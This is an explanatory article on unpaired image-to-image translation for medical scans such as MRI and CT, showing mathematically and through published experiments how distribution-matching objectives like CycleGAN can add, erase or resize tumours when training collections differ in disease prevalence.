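# Unpaired image translation in medical imaging: how translated scans can change clinical content, and how they are checked

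## What is unpaired image translation, and why is it used on medical scans?

Unpaired image translation is a machine-learning technique that turns images of one kind into images of another, without training examples that show the same subject both ways. In medicine, it can turn a head MRI into a head CT, one type of MRI into another, or scans from one hospital's scanner into scans that look like another's. Researchers call the input type the source domain and the intended output type the target domain. Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation*, describe the aim as an image with the same content, such as the same patient or organ, and a different appearance.

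*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, the best-known method, and demonstrated it on photographs and paintings, for example by turning horses into zebras. Within months, *Deep MR to CT Synthesis using Unpaired Data* (Wolterink, Dinkla and colleagues, 2017) applied it to the brain scans of radiotherapy patients. Unpaired translation is useful in medicine because hospitals hold many scans but few matched sets. However, the training objective compares collections of images, not individual patients, so a translated scan can look convincing and still lack a tumour that the patient has, or show one that the patient does not have.

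### What each kind of scan shows

Computed tomography (CT) passes X-rays through the body from many angles and computes, point by point, how strongly the tissue weakens them. The values sit on a fixed scale, the Hounsfield unit (HU):

$$\mathrm{HU} = 1000 \times \frac{\mu_{\text{tissue}} - \mu_{\text{water}}}{\mu_{\text{water}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the attenuation coefficient, which measures that weakening. Water is 0 and air is −1000. StatPearls gives roughly −80 to 80 for soft tissue and 300 to 1000 for hard bone, so bone stands out on CT while soft tissues look much alike. According to *SynthRAD2025 Grand Challenge dataset* (Thummerer, van der Bijl and colleagues, 2025), CT remains the standard for planning radiotherapy because it supplies the electron densities from which software calculates the radiation dose. Cone-beam CT uses a compact scanner mounted on the treatment machine, and staff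 use it to check the patient's position before each session. Its images are more degraded by scattered radiation, and most clinics do not calculate dose from them.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) makes images without X-rays. A strong magnet aligns protons in the body's water, a radio pulse disturbs them, and the scanner records the signal they give off as they settle. The timing of the pulses determines which tissue property most affects the image, so the same anatomy looks different under each timing scheme, or sequence. The table is based on Case Western Reserve University's *Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) of the Brain and Spine*; its last row gives typical values for the time between pulses and the delay before the scanner reads the signal.

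| | T1-weighted | T2-weighted | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebrospinal fluid | dark | bright | dark |
| White matter | light | dark grey | dark grey |
| Cortex | grey | light grey | light grey |
| Inflammation | dark | bright | bright |
| Pulse interval / delay (ms) | 500 / 14 | 4000 / 90 | 9000 / 114 |

T1 images are used mainly to show anatomy. Fluid and many lesions both appear bright on T2 images, so a lesion beside one of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles is easy to miss. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) darkens the normal fluid and leaves the lesion bright.

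Positron emission tomography (PET) maps function by recording where an injected radioactive tracer, most often the sugar-like compound FDG, collects in the body. Its spatial resolution is only about 3.5 to 5 millimetres, which is one reason hospitals combine PET with CT.

Translating MRI to CT requires more than remapping each pixel's brightness. Wolterink and colleagues point out that bone, air and the fluid in the ventricles can have similar brightness on MRI but very different values on CT. A network therefore has to infer from the surrounding shapes which of them a dark MRI pixel represents.

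The same patient can also look different on two scanners of the same type. MRI brightness has no standard scale like CT's Hounsfield scale, and Dohmen and colleagues note that one tissue may take different values depending on the scanner, its software version and the neighbouring tissue. For the chest MRIs that Thummerer and colleagues gathered, one centre used a 1.5-tesla scanner and a T1-weighted sequence lasting three to six minutes, while another used a 0.35-tesla magnet built into a treatment machine and a different sequence lasting 17 to 25 seconds. CT scans also vary in X-ray voltage and slice thickness, but their values are easier to compare.

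### Why matched scans are scarce

A paired training set needs two scans of each patient, one per domain, aligned so that a given pixel shows the same spot in both. A second scan takes time and money, and CT adds a dose of radiation, so few patients have one purely for research.

Patients also move between scans. The 24 people in Wolterink and colleagues' study had MRI and CT on the same day, in the same position, under a mask that held the head still. Even after the researchers aligned the scans by computer, mismatches remained in the throat, mouth, vertebrae and nasal cavities. Chests and abdomens are harder to align. A CT scanner can capture the chest in one held breath, but a PET scan lasts through many breaths, so the two images don't line up near the diaphragm.

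The largest efforts to pair scans have taken a lot of work. Thummerer and colleagues assembled 2,362 pairs from five European university hospitals, only two of which had suitable chest MRIs. For the associated competition, the organizers warped each reference CT to fit the patient's other scan before scoring the results (*Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy*, 2026).

Archives contain scans from many patients who have had only one type of scan of a given body part. Unlike paired training, unpaired training can use these scans.

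### Paired and unpaired training

Paired training uses matched scans $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a patient's source scan and $y_i$ is the same patient's target scan. The network translates $x_i$, and training reduces the difference between the result and $y_i$. Unpaired training uses a set of source images and a set of target images, with no information about which source image matches which target image.

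Paired training does not always give better results. Wolterink and colleagues trained one network on paired scans and another on unpaired scans from 18 patients, then tested both on six others. The average error against the real CT was 73.7 HU with unpaired training and 89.4 HU with paired training, and the paired network's images were blurrier. The researchers suspect that misaligned pairs caused the worse results. However, their unpaired set was the same patients' scans in shuffled order, which they acknowledge may have helped the unpaired network.

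Kiani Kalejahi, Danishvar and Rajabi (2026) found the reverse in *GAN-Based Cross-Modality Brain MRI Synthesis*. They used tumour patients whose T1 and T2 images were already well aligned, and drew the unpaired slices from different people. On a similarity score where 1 means identical, paired training reached 0.90 to 0.92 and unpaired training 0.82 to 0.85. The unpaired network also sometimes smoothed over subtle lesions. The most likely explanation for both results is that training on well-aligned pairs helps, but training on poorly aligned pairs can work less well than unpaired training.

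### The CycleGAN objective, term by term

CycleGAN trains four networks together. The generator $G$ turns source images $x$ into target-like images, and the generator $F$ does the reverse. The discriminator $D_Y$ scores how much an image resembles a real target image, from 0 for fake to 1 for real, and the discriminator $D_X$ does the same for source images.

The adversarial loss sets generator against discriminator:

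$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(G(x)))]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all images in a domain. Training adjusts $D_Y$ to increase this quantity, which is large when real images score near 1 and translated ones near 0. It adjusts $G$ to decrease the quantity, which is small when translated images score as real. If training reaches a point where neither network can improve further, the translated images as a group are indistinguishable from the real ones, which is called distribution matching. Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable.

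An adversarial loss on its own leaves $G$ free to ignore its input. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, a network that they trained this way produced the same output whatever photograph went in. They therefore added the cycle-consistency loss, which requires that a translation, translated back, return the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert G(F(y)) - y \rVert_1\big]$$

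The double bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute pixel differences.

The identity loss is an optional extra. Zhu and colleagues introduced it because their network kept turning Monet's daytime scenes into sunset photographs, a change of tint to which the other losses had no objection. It feeds each generator an image that already belongs to its output domain and penalizes any change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\lVert G(y) - y \rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\lVert F(x) - x \rVert_1\big]$$

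Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, instead penalize the difference between a scan $x$ and its translation $G(x)$. They add that this penalty is poorly suited to very different domains, where it needs a small weight. Between MRI and CT, for example, a good translation has to change nearly every pixel.

The full objective adds the parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_X) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}$$

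Zhu and colleagues weighted the cycle-consistency loss by $\lambda = 10$, and Wolterink and colleagues kept that weight in their medical version, which had no identity loss.

### One FLAIR slice through a training step

Suppose the task is to turn FLAIR scans into T1 scans. The software picks one FLAIR slice $x$ from patient A, who has a patch of inflammation beside a ventricle, and one T1 slice $y$ from patient B, who is healthy.

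$G$ converts $x$ into a candidate T1 slice. In a correct translation, the white matter goes from dark grey to light, the ventricle stays dark, and the inflamed patch changes from bright to dark. $D_Y$ scores the candidate in overlapping squares of 70 by 70 pixels, so its scores depend more on local texture than on the whole head. If it scores every square 0.3, the adversarial loss for $G$ with squared errors is $(0.3 - 1)^2 = 0.49$.

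Next, $F$ turns the candidate back into a FLAIR slice, which is compared with $x$. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the average difference is 0.02, the cycle term contributes $10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$. For the identity term, $G$ receives patient B's real T1 slice and should return it unchanged. An average change of 0.01 adds $5 \times 0.01 = 0.05$. The total for this direction is 0.74, and the software then runs the same calculation in the other direction, from $y$ through $F$ and back.

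The software then calculates how each of the generators' weights affects the total and adjusts them all slightly to lower it. It updates the discriminators separately, using real slices and translated ones from a store of the last 50. The store keeps the training from oscillating. The process then repeats with the next two slices. Wolterink and colleagues passed through their data 200 times, which took 52 hours on one graphics processor. After that, translating a new MRI took about ten seconds and required only $G$.

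### Newer methods

Much recent work replaces adversarial training with other ways of producing realistic images. Diffusion models learn to remove noise step by step until an image emerges. Flow matching learns a velocity field that carries samples smoothly from one distribution to another. Schrödinger bridges also connect two distributions, but through a series of random intermediate steps. *WFM* (2026), for example, uses flow matching to fill in missing MRI sequences, assuming that source and target share their anatomy and differ only in contrast.

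Diffusion models often replace adversarial training only in part. SynDiff, an unpaired method that *PredRA* (2026) lists among medical diffusion models, combines diffusion with an adversarial component. *DMD-augmented Unpaired Neural Schrödinger Bridge for Ultra-Low Field MRI Enhancement* (2026) uses a Schrödinger bridge to convert brain scans from a weak 64-millitesla magnet into the style of 3-tesla scans. It keeps the bridge's discriminator and adds guidance from a diffusion model trained on real 3-tesla scans.

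The change matters less for unpaired translation than it may seem. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) review adversarial networks, flow matching and Schrödinger bridges and conclude that "explicit distribution matching remains the central ingredient across these approaches".

### What researchers use it for

One use is to fill in a missing MRI sequence. Patients move, scanning time runs out and protocols differ, so an examination may lack the T2 or FLAIR images that a radiologist or tumour-outlining program needs. Researchers also aim to produce contrast-enhanced images from scans done with little or no contrast agent.

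Radiotherapy is another large area. Planning normally uses an MRI to outline the tumour and a CT to calculate the dose. Software can compute a synthetic CT from the MRI, which would spare the patient the CT scan. A synthetic CT computed from cone-beam CT would let clinics recalculate the dose as the body changes during treatment. According to *Application of artificial intelligence in paediatric oncology imaging*, nearly half of image-translation studies generate other modalities from MRI, and a quarter turn cone-beam CT into CT. The review adds that children, who are sensitive to radiation, may benefit in particular.

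Harmonization keeps the modality the same but makes scans from different sites look as if they came from one scanner, so that a study or diagnostic program can pool them. Developers also use translated images to train other models. For example, if experts have outlined organs on CT scans, translating those scans into MRI-like images produces MRI training examples to which the outlines still apply, provided that the anatomy has not shifted. Quite possibly no clinician ever looks at these training images.

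All of these uses require the translated scan to still describe the same patient, but for patient A most of the objective concerns other people. The adversarial loss measures only how closely the translated slice resembles T1 slices in general, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mappings would satisfy it equally well. The identity loss tests $G$ on real T1 slices, which come from other patients. The cycle loss uses patient A's own scan, but it compares the FLAIR slice only with its reconstruction. No term includes patient A's real T1 scan, which would show whether the translation had preserved the inflamed patch. This leaves open whether comparing a scan with its own reconstruction is enough to keep a lesion in the right place.

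## How can translation add or remove a tumour?

Prevalence mismatch means that a disease is more or less common in the target training images than in the source images. Distribution matching applies to the frequency of disease as well as to the look of each image. If tumours are common in the source scans and rare in the target scans, the outputs can match the target only if some tumours vanish. Comparing a scan with its own reconstruction is not enough to protect a lesion when there is such a mismatch.

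### The arithmetic of prevalence mismatch

If 500 of 1,000 FLAIR scans show a tumour but only 10% of the target T1 scans do, a translation that matches the T1 distribution perfectly will produce 100 T1-like scans with a tumour. A network that adds no tumours to healthy scans must then erase them from 400 of the 500 scans, or 80%.

With the figures reversed, 100 of the 1,000 source scans show a tumour and half of the target scans do. To match the target proportion, 500 of the translated scans must show a tumour. Even if the network keeps all 100 real tumours, it has to add one to 400 of the 900 healthy scans, or about 44%.

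For the general case, let $p$ be the share of source scans with a tumour and $q$ the share of target scans with one. Let $e$ be the fraction of tumour scans that lose their tumour in translation, and $a$ the fraction of healthy scans that gain one. The output then contains the tumours that survive plus the tumours that the network adds, and a perfect match requires

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)\,a = q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\,e - (1-p)\,a = p - q$$

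The right-hand version gives the share of all scans that lose a tumour, minus the share that gain one. Matching fixes only this difference. The least change that satisfies it is

$$e = 1 - \frac{q}{p} \;\text{ if } q < p, \qquad a = \frac{q-p}{1-p} \;\text{ if } q > p$$

| Source scans with a tumour | Target scans with a tumour | Least change for a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 80% of tumours vanish |
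| 50% | 40% | 20% of tumours vanish |
| 5% | 1% | 80% of tumours vanish |
| 10% | 50% | 44% of healthy scans gain a tumour |
| 20% | 30% | 12.5% of healthy scans gain a tumour |
| 1% | 5% | 4% of healthy scans gain a tumour |

In the third row, a gap of four percentage points removes as large a fraction of the tumours as a gap of forty, because the fraction removed depends on the ratio of the two shares. When a disease is rare, two collections can therefore have almost the same composition and still differ enough for translation to remove most of the lesions.

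These figures are minimums. In the first row, a network that erased 90% of the tumours and added a tumour to 10% of the healthy scans would match the target just as well. With equal shares the minimum is zero, so the network can match the target without adding or removing any tumours, but one that swapped sick and healthy patients one for one would still satisfy the equation.

Only the shares of tumour images in the training data matter, because the network is fixed once training ends. A hospital whose own patients have few tumours would get a network with the same tendency to erase them.

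*Neural Optimal Transport with General Cost Functionals* (2022) uses handwritten digits to show how matching a target set can force a translation to change an image's class. Its translation method is built to keep each digit's class wherever it can. The source images came from two classes in equal numbers, while the target images came from three. To match the target, one third of the images in each source class had to become the new digit. The trained network kept the first two classes as far as it could and turned the remaining images into the third.

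### How the discriminator enforces the match

The pressure on the generator comes from the discriminator's scores. Suppose the images differ only in whether they show a tumour. An optimal discriminator then gives each kind of image, with or without a tumour, a score equal to its frequency among real target images divided by the sum of its frequencies among real target images and translated ones.

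If the generator at first translates faithfully, 50% of its outputs show a tumour, compared with 10% of the real T1 scans. A correct translation of a tumour patient's scan scores $0.1/(0.1+0.5) \approx 0.17$, while a correct translation of a healthy patient's scan scores $0.9/(0.9+0.5) \approx 0.64$. The generator can therefore lower its loss by making tumour scans look healthy, until only 10% of its outputs show a tumour and both kinds score 0.5.

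Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues (2022), in *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks*, a review of cancer imaging, give the same explanation: the discriminator comes to treat a feature that is more common in one domain as a sign that an image is real. Developers can also use this effect on purpose. In *Mammo-GAN-Assisted Deep Network Training Scheme for Lesion Detection*, a CycleGAN trained on normal and lesion patches of mammograms both simulated and removed lesions.

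The cycle loss pushes the other way, since a tumour missing from the translation should be harder to restore. But it is only one term in the total loss, so the trained network is a compromise between the terms. The formula therefore gives the point training pushes towards, and only an experiment can show how close a network gets to it.

### The experiment of Cohen, Luck and Honari

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, repeatedly trained the same kinds of network to turn FLAIR images into T1, changing only the mixture of sick and healthy images. They used synthetic brain images from BraTS 2013, a public benchmark for outlining brain tumours, because the tumours are easy to see and each FLAIR slice comes with a matching T1 slice that shows the correct output.

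They started with 1,700 slices, half with tumours and half healthy. They set aside 300 for testing, 53% of them with tumours, and built the training sets from the other 1,400. The share of tumour slices in the target domain went from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. At each step they trained three models with different losses, which makes 33 models:

- CycleGAN, with unpaired slices. The source domain stayed at 50% tumours throughout, so every step except the middle one had a prevalence mismatch.
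- A conditional GAN, with paired slices. Its discriminator sees the source slice together with the candidate translation and judges whether the two belong together.
- An L1 loss, with paired slices and no discriminator. Training only reduces the absolute pixel difference from the true T1 slice.

For the two paired losses, the source and target domains necessarily had the same share of tumours, so the researchers varied both shares together from 0% to 100%. A small neural network, rather than a doctor, classified each translated test slice as healthy or tumour. It was correct on 80% of the test set. The researchers also measured the pixel error against the true T1 slice.

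For CycleGAN, the share of test slices classified as showing a tumour rose with the share of tumours in the target domain. If translation had preserved the patients' content, the share of test slices classified this way would have been the same for all 11 models of a given loss. The CycleGAN model trained on only healthy T1 slices removed tumours, and the one trained on only tumour slices added them to healthy brains. The change was larger for CycleGAN than for the other two losses.

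The conditional GAN gave steadier classifications, but its pixel error changed with the mixture. In the example images, the tumour gradually appeared and grew as the tumour share of the mixture increased.

The model trained with L1 loss gave the most consistent results and failed clearly only when the training data contained no tumours but the test slices did. When trained only on tumour slices, it still translated healthy slices. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the healthy tissue around the tumour in every training slice, from which the network can learn how healthy tissue should look.

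### How much the experiment proves

The intermediate mixtures matter more than the extremes, because no hospital would knowingly train on a target collection that contains only tumours. Cohen and colleagues themselves call their opening example a caricature. CycleGAN's output followed the mixture across the range, as the formula predicts, so the effect is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the end points.

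The weak classifier distorts the size of the effect more than its direction. If it mislabels 20% of slices with tumours and 20% of those without, and a share $s$ of the translated slices truly shows a tumour, it labels a share $0.8s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.6s$ as showing one. A true change from 0% to 100% would then appear as a change from 20% to 80%, so errors of this sort flatten a trend without creating one. Artefacts in translated slices are a more serious worry, because they could mislead a classifier in ways that vary from model to model. The added and missing tumours are visible in the images, which provides a partial check.

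The classifier also misses some changes. Cohen and colleagues show slices that it labelled correctly for all 33 models. In the tumour slices among these, the tumour still shrank when tumours were rare in training and grew when they were common. A tumour of the wrong size could also affect treatment, so counting changed labels understates how much the content changes.

Each combination of loss and mixture had only one model, and two runs of CycleGAN can differ by chance. *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) treats this variation as a problem and corrects the tumours' appearance after translation. With about 150 test slices of each kind, a ten-point difference between neighbouring steps could be partly noise, but a trend over 11 steps is much less likely to be noise.

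A network that sees a whole volume has more evidence that a tumour is real than one that sees single slices, because the tumour continues from slice to slice. Using single slices also creates mismatches between collections that don't show up when counting patients. If every patient in both collections has a tumour, but it spans 30 of 100 slices in the first collection and 20 of 100 in the second, a slice-based network that translates from the first to the second and perfectly matches its share of tumour slices would erase the tumour from a third of the slices that show it.

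The experiment's main limitation is that it used synthetic images. Simulated tumours are probably more uniform than real ones, and so easier to add or remove convincingly. We can't tell from this experiment alone whether real scans behave the same way.

### Real scans

Researchers were slow to follow up on the work of Cohen and colleagues. Osuala and colleagues reviewed 164 publications on adversarial networks in cancer imaging, and their overview lists only that work under feature hallucinations. Later studies on real scans report tumours and lesions that change in translation, though the studies usually had a different aim.

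Translation can remove tumours even when both image collections come from patients with the same disease. In *Cross-modality (CT-MRI) prior augmented deep learning for robust lung tumor segmentation*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2019) set out to make MRI-like training images from CT, using CT scans of 377 patients with non-small cell lung cancer and T2 MRI scans of 28 others with the same disease. CycleGAN lost tumours in the translation. They argue that a network trained with adversarial and cycle losses learns only the global structures that appear often, and that tumours vary too much between patients to be learned this way. Tumours in the MRI group ranged from 0.28 to 264 cubic centimetres.

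This points to a limit of the arithmetic above, which treats "tumour" as a single category. Two collections can contain the same share of tumours and still differ in how many are small, lie next to the heart, or have dead tissue at the centre. Each of these features has its own $p$ and $q$, and a rare one may barely affect the loss. The network can then drop that feature even if its $p$ and $q$ are equal.

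Ren, Dey and colleagues (2021), in *Segmentation-Renormalized Deep Feature Modulation for Unpaired Image Harmonization*, saw similar changes in real FLAIR scans of people with multiple sclerosis. CycleGAN inverted the contrast of a lesion, and a variant with an added segmentation loss removed one. They also ran a lesion-outlining program trained on the target scanner's images and scored it with the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with experts' outlines from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Translation with CycleGAN lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.26 for one pair of scanners and raised it from 0.37 to 0.42 for another. There were only five patients per scanner, so the amount of disease could easily have differed between the groups. That mismatch is one of several possible causes of the changes, but Ren and colleagues did not vary the amount of disease to test it.

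*A Computationally Virtual Histological Staining Method to Ovarian Cancer Tissue* provides a stronger case of uneven collections, using microscope images of tissue. It describes the data in its two domains as extremely uneven, and its CycleGAN produced many sharp holes where the input showed normal texture.

One result suggests that training only on patients with tumours does not always lead a network to invent disease. *Memory-efficient GAN-based Domain Translation of High Resolution 3D Medical Images* (2020) describes a network trained on BraTS volumes, all from patients with tumours, that takes a tumour mask as part of its input. When the researchers left the mask out, no tumours appeared, probably because the mask had marked each tumour's location during training and the network did not have to infer it. This evidence is a visual impression of example images.

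Cohen and colleagues changed the share of disease step by step, but none of these medical studies did. These studies show that content changes happen on real scans, but not how much of the change a given mismatch causes.

### Newer methods and milder mismatches

The arithmetic does not depend on adversarial networks, so it should hold for any method that matches distributions. The best tests come from work on optimal transport, a family of methods that turn one distribution into another while changing each image as little as possible. Researchers in that field call the problem class imbalance, and they study a remedy called unbalanced transport, which relaxes the requirement that the distributions match exactly.

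*Light Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2023) tests the effect of mismatched image sets on pictures of faces, where the task was to make young people look adult while keeping other attributes the same. The young faces included about 15,000 men and 23,000 women, and the adult faces had a different balance. This mismatch is far milder than when every image in one set has a feature, such as a tumour, and none in the other does. Methods that matched the target closely were very good at producing adult faces but kept the original attributes less often than the paper's own method, which relaxes the match. *Unbalancedness in Neural Monge Maps Improves Unpaired Domain Translation* (Eyring, Klein and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that relaxing the match helped flow matching preserve relevant features.

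These results are evidence that exact matching changes the content, since loosening it reduces the change. *UOTIP* (2026) explains that the relaxed map gives source samples different weights, so a group making up 20% of the source can correspond to a group making up 30% of the target. Under exact matching, by the formula above, at least 12.5% of the other source samples would have to be translated into that group. However, these results are for faces, and the size of the effect may not carry over to scans.

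The problem has also persisted in other fields since CycleGAN. *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) describes translated street scenes containing objects that were not in the original images as a critical yet overlooked issue in unpaired translation.

### Why paired training helps, and where it fails

Pairing removes the mismatch because both domains then contain the same patients, so $p$ and $q$ are equal and the least change is zero. Erasing a tumour also directly increases the pixel difference that the network is trained to minimise.

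*Virtual Histology with Photon Absorption Remote Sensing* (2023) compares two versions of CycleGAN on real tissue, one trained on unpaired images and the other on loosely aligned pairs. Both were trained to imitate a standard laboratory stain that colours cell nuclei. The unpaired version put the nuclear stain across connective tissue, falsely suggesting that nuclei were there. The paired version did not make this error. Since both used the same type of network, the improvement most likely came from the pairing.

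Some of the effect remains. Cohen and colleagues note that a conditional discriminator can devote more or less of its capacity to tumours depending on how often they appear in the training data. Even a plain pixel loss weights a feature by its share of the training pixels. Suppose that 1% of training slices show a tumour and that the tumour fills 2% of each of those slices. Tumour pixels then make up 0.02% of the total, and a network could get every one of them wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

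The second weakness is that pairing balances only the features present in the pairs. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion*, in effect repeated the 0% condition on real BraTS scans with a newer kind of network, a diffusion model. They trained it on pairs of healthy brain images and then gave it brains with tumours. It rendered the tumour tissue as healthy white matter. A tumour-outlining program run on the translated images reached a Dice score of only 0.194.

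Kim and colleagues then used an anomaly detector to mark the unfamiliar region in the input, generated that region separately and merged it with the rest of the image. This raised the Dice score to 0.590 without any retraining, so the same network could draw something closer to a tumour once the healthy surroundings no longer influenced that region. Part of the failure seems to occur because healthy tissue is the most plausible way to fill a patch when the rest of the brain looks healthy.

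This failure came from a mismatch between the training data and the new patient, because the diffusion model's training data contained no tumours in either domain. CycleGAN's error came instead from a mismatch between the source and target collections, which pushed it to lower the number of tumours in its output. Unpaired networks are exposed to both kinds of error.

### Why unknown diseases cannot be balanced in advance

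Researchers who know which scans show a tumour can correct a known mismatch by selecting images until both collections have the same share of tumour scans. In the first example, they could match the 10% target by keeping all 500 healthy source scans and only 56 of the 500 with tumours. This discards 444 of the scans from which the network would learn what tumours look like. Adding tumour scans to the target collection would be better, if the hospital has them.

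Selecting scans to balance the two collections requires labels in both for every feature that might matter, including tumours, strokes, old surgery, bleeding, swelling and the normal changes of ageing. Anatomy matters too. *ContourDiff* (2024) describes a structural bias in many medical datasets, in which the shapes of organs or bones differ consistently between the input and output collections. Even if each feature is balanced separately, a combination such as a small tumour in an elderly brain can remain unevenly represented, and ten yes-or-no features already produce 1,024 combinations.

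The approach fails for rare diseases even when both collections come from the same population. If a disease affects one scan in 1,000, a random collection of 1,400 scans has about a 25% chance of containing no cases. With two such collections, there is about a 37% chance that only one contains the disease, and no one would notice the mismatch unless they were looking for that disease.

Some conditions have no label because nobody recognized them when the scans were collected, and others appear only after training. Cohen and colleagues give a new disease as their example of a label missing at training time, and they advise doctors against interpreting translated images directly partly because such hidden labels are possible. In their experiment, they knew the tumour share and could set it to 50%. For an unlabelled condition, $p$ and $q$ are both unknown, so the formula can't be used to calculate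 how many patients a translation will change.

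## Does the training objective single out the correct translation?

Giving both collections the same share of tumours removes the pressure to add or erase them, but it does not force the network to keep each tumour in the right patient's scan. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 scans in each collection show a tumour. A network could erase all 100 tumours and add one to 100 of the 900 healthy scans, and its outputs would still match the target exactly. If the second generator reversed these changes, the cycle loss would also be zero.

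The same ambiguity affects every feature of an image. De Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019) point out in *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* that, for finite collections, any one-to-one pairing of source images with target images satisfies both of CycleGAN's main requirements. A network could turn beach photographs into mountain paintings and mountain photographs into beach paintings without raising either loss. With one FLAIR slice and one T1 slice from each of five patients, there are 120 ways to pair the FLAIR slices with the T1 slices, and only one is correct.

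### How an 8 mm lesion becomes 22 mm

Suppose that every patient has one lesion, and that the diameters in both collections follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15 mm and a standard deviation of 4 mm. A correct translation keeps each diameter $x$, but a network could instead draw each lesion with diameter $30 - x$. It would turn an 8 mm lesion into a 22 mm one and vice versa, and only lesions of exactly 15 mm would keep their correct diameter.

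The bell curve is symmetric around 15 mm, so lesions near 8 mm are as common as lesions near 22 mm. The translated diameters therefore have the same distribution as before, with about 4% still below 8 mm, and a discriminator that compares the two collections can't detect a difference. Yet the average error in diameter is 6.4 mm, and a round lesion translated from 8 to 22 mm has about 21 times its original volume.

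The symmetry simplifies the example but isn't necessary. Real collections often contain many small lesions and few large ones. A network could still reverse the ranking of sizes, giving the smallest lesion the diameter of the largest and a lesion at the 10th percentile the diameter at the 90th. This leaves the distribution of sizes unchanged, whatever its shape.

### Push-forward, automorphism and identifiability

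Three definitions make the problem precise. The push-forward of a distribution is the distribution of outputs that a map produces when its inputs come from that distribution. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of source scans and $\nu$ the distribution of target scans. The push-forward $G_*\mu$ gives any set $A$ of target-type images the probability that $G$ sends a source scan into it:

$$(G_*\mu)(A) = \mu(\{x : G(x) \in A\})$$

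Distribution matching is the requirement that $G_*\mu = \nu$.

A measure-preserving automorphism is a reversible map $\varphi$ from a domain to itself that leaves the distribution unchanged:

$$\varphi_*\mu = \mu$$

The lesion map $x \mapsto 30 - x$ is an example. The identity map, which leaves every image unchanged, is a trivial and harmless one.

Identifiability means that the objective has only one best solution, the correct one. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, define it through the correct translation $G^\star$ and any optimal solution $\hat{G}$ of the objective:

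$$\hat{G}(x) = G^\star(x) \quad \text{for almost every } x$$

"Almost every" allows exceptions that together have probability zero. Identifiability depends on the objective and the data distributions, not on the method used to search for a solution during training.

### Why the loss stays at zero

Moriakov and colleagues studied which pairs of generators bring the CycleGAN loss to zero. In their version, the adversarial terms become a divergence, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are the same. A perfect pair $(G, F)$ therefore matches both distributions and reconstructs every image:

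$$G_*\mu = \nu, \qquad F_*\nu = \mu, \qquad F(G(x)) = x, \qquad G(F(y)) = y$$

By their Proposition 2.1, for any such pair $G$ and $F$ and any non-trivial automorphism $\varphi$ of the source domain, $G \circ \varphi$ and $\varphi^{-1} \circ F$ form a different pair that also has zero loss. Here $\circ$ means that the map on the right acts first.

The proof is short. The new generators still match the distributions, because $\varphi$ leaves the source distribution unchanged before $G$ acts on it, and $\varphi^{-1}$ leaves it unchanged after $F$ has acted:

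$$(G \circ \varphi)_*\mu = G_*(\varphi_*\mu) = G_*\mu = \nu, \qquad (\varphi^{-1} \circ F)_*\nu = \varphi^{-1}_*\mu = \mu$$

The reconstructions are still perfect, because $\varphi$ and its inverse cancel:

$$\varphi^{-1}(F(G(\varphi(x)))) = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x)) = x, \qquad G(\varphi(\varphi^{-1}(F(y)))) = G(F(y)) = y$$

Finally, the new pair must differ from the original. If $G \circ \varphi$ were the same as $G$, applying $F$ to both would give $\varphi(x) = x$ for almost every scan, so $\varphi$ would be trivial, contrary to assumption.

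In the lesion example, $\varphi$ turns a FLAIR scan with an 8 mm lesion into one with a 22 mm lesion, and $G$ translates that scan correctly into T1. A single network can do both steps. The return network converts the T1 scan back to FLAIR and shrinks the lesion to 8 mm, so the reconstruction matches the original scan exactly.

Proposition 2.2 is the converse. If $(G, F)$ and $(G', F')$ both have zero loss, exactly one automorphism converts the first pair into the second, namely $\varphi = F \circ G'$. The errors that zero loss permits therefore correspond exactly to the nontrivial automorphisms of the source distribution. If the distribution has only the trivial automorphism, only the correct translation has zero loss.

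Neither proposition depends on adversarial training. Shrestha and Fu make the same argument for any method that relies on distribution matching, and newer methods show the same problem. In examples from *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025), both CycleGAN and flow matching turned portrait photographs into cartoons of unrelated people.

### Do scans have such automorphisms?

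Moriakov and colleagues prove that a non-trivial automorphism exists whenever part of the distribution is continuous, or when two isolated images have the same probability. Their proof treats the continuous part as an interval from 0 to $c$. Reversing the interval with the map $x \mapsto c - x$ gives one automorphism, and swapping non-overlapping stretches of equal length gives infinitely many more. They argue that the distribution of real images has a continuous part because properties such as object size and lighting vary continuously.

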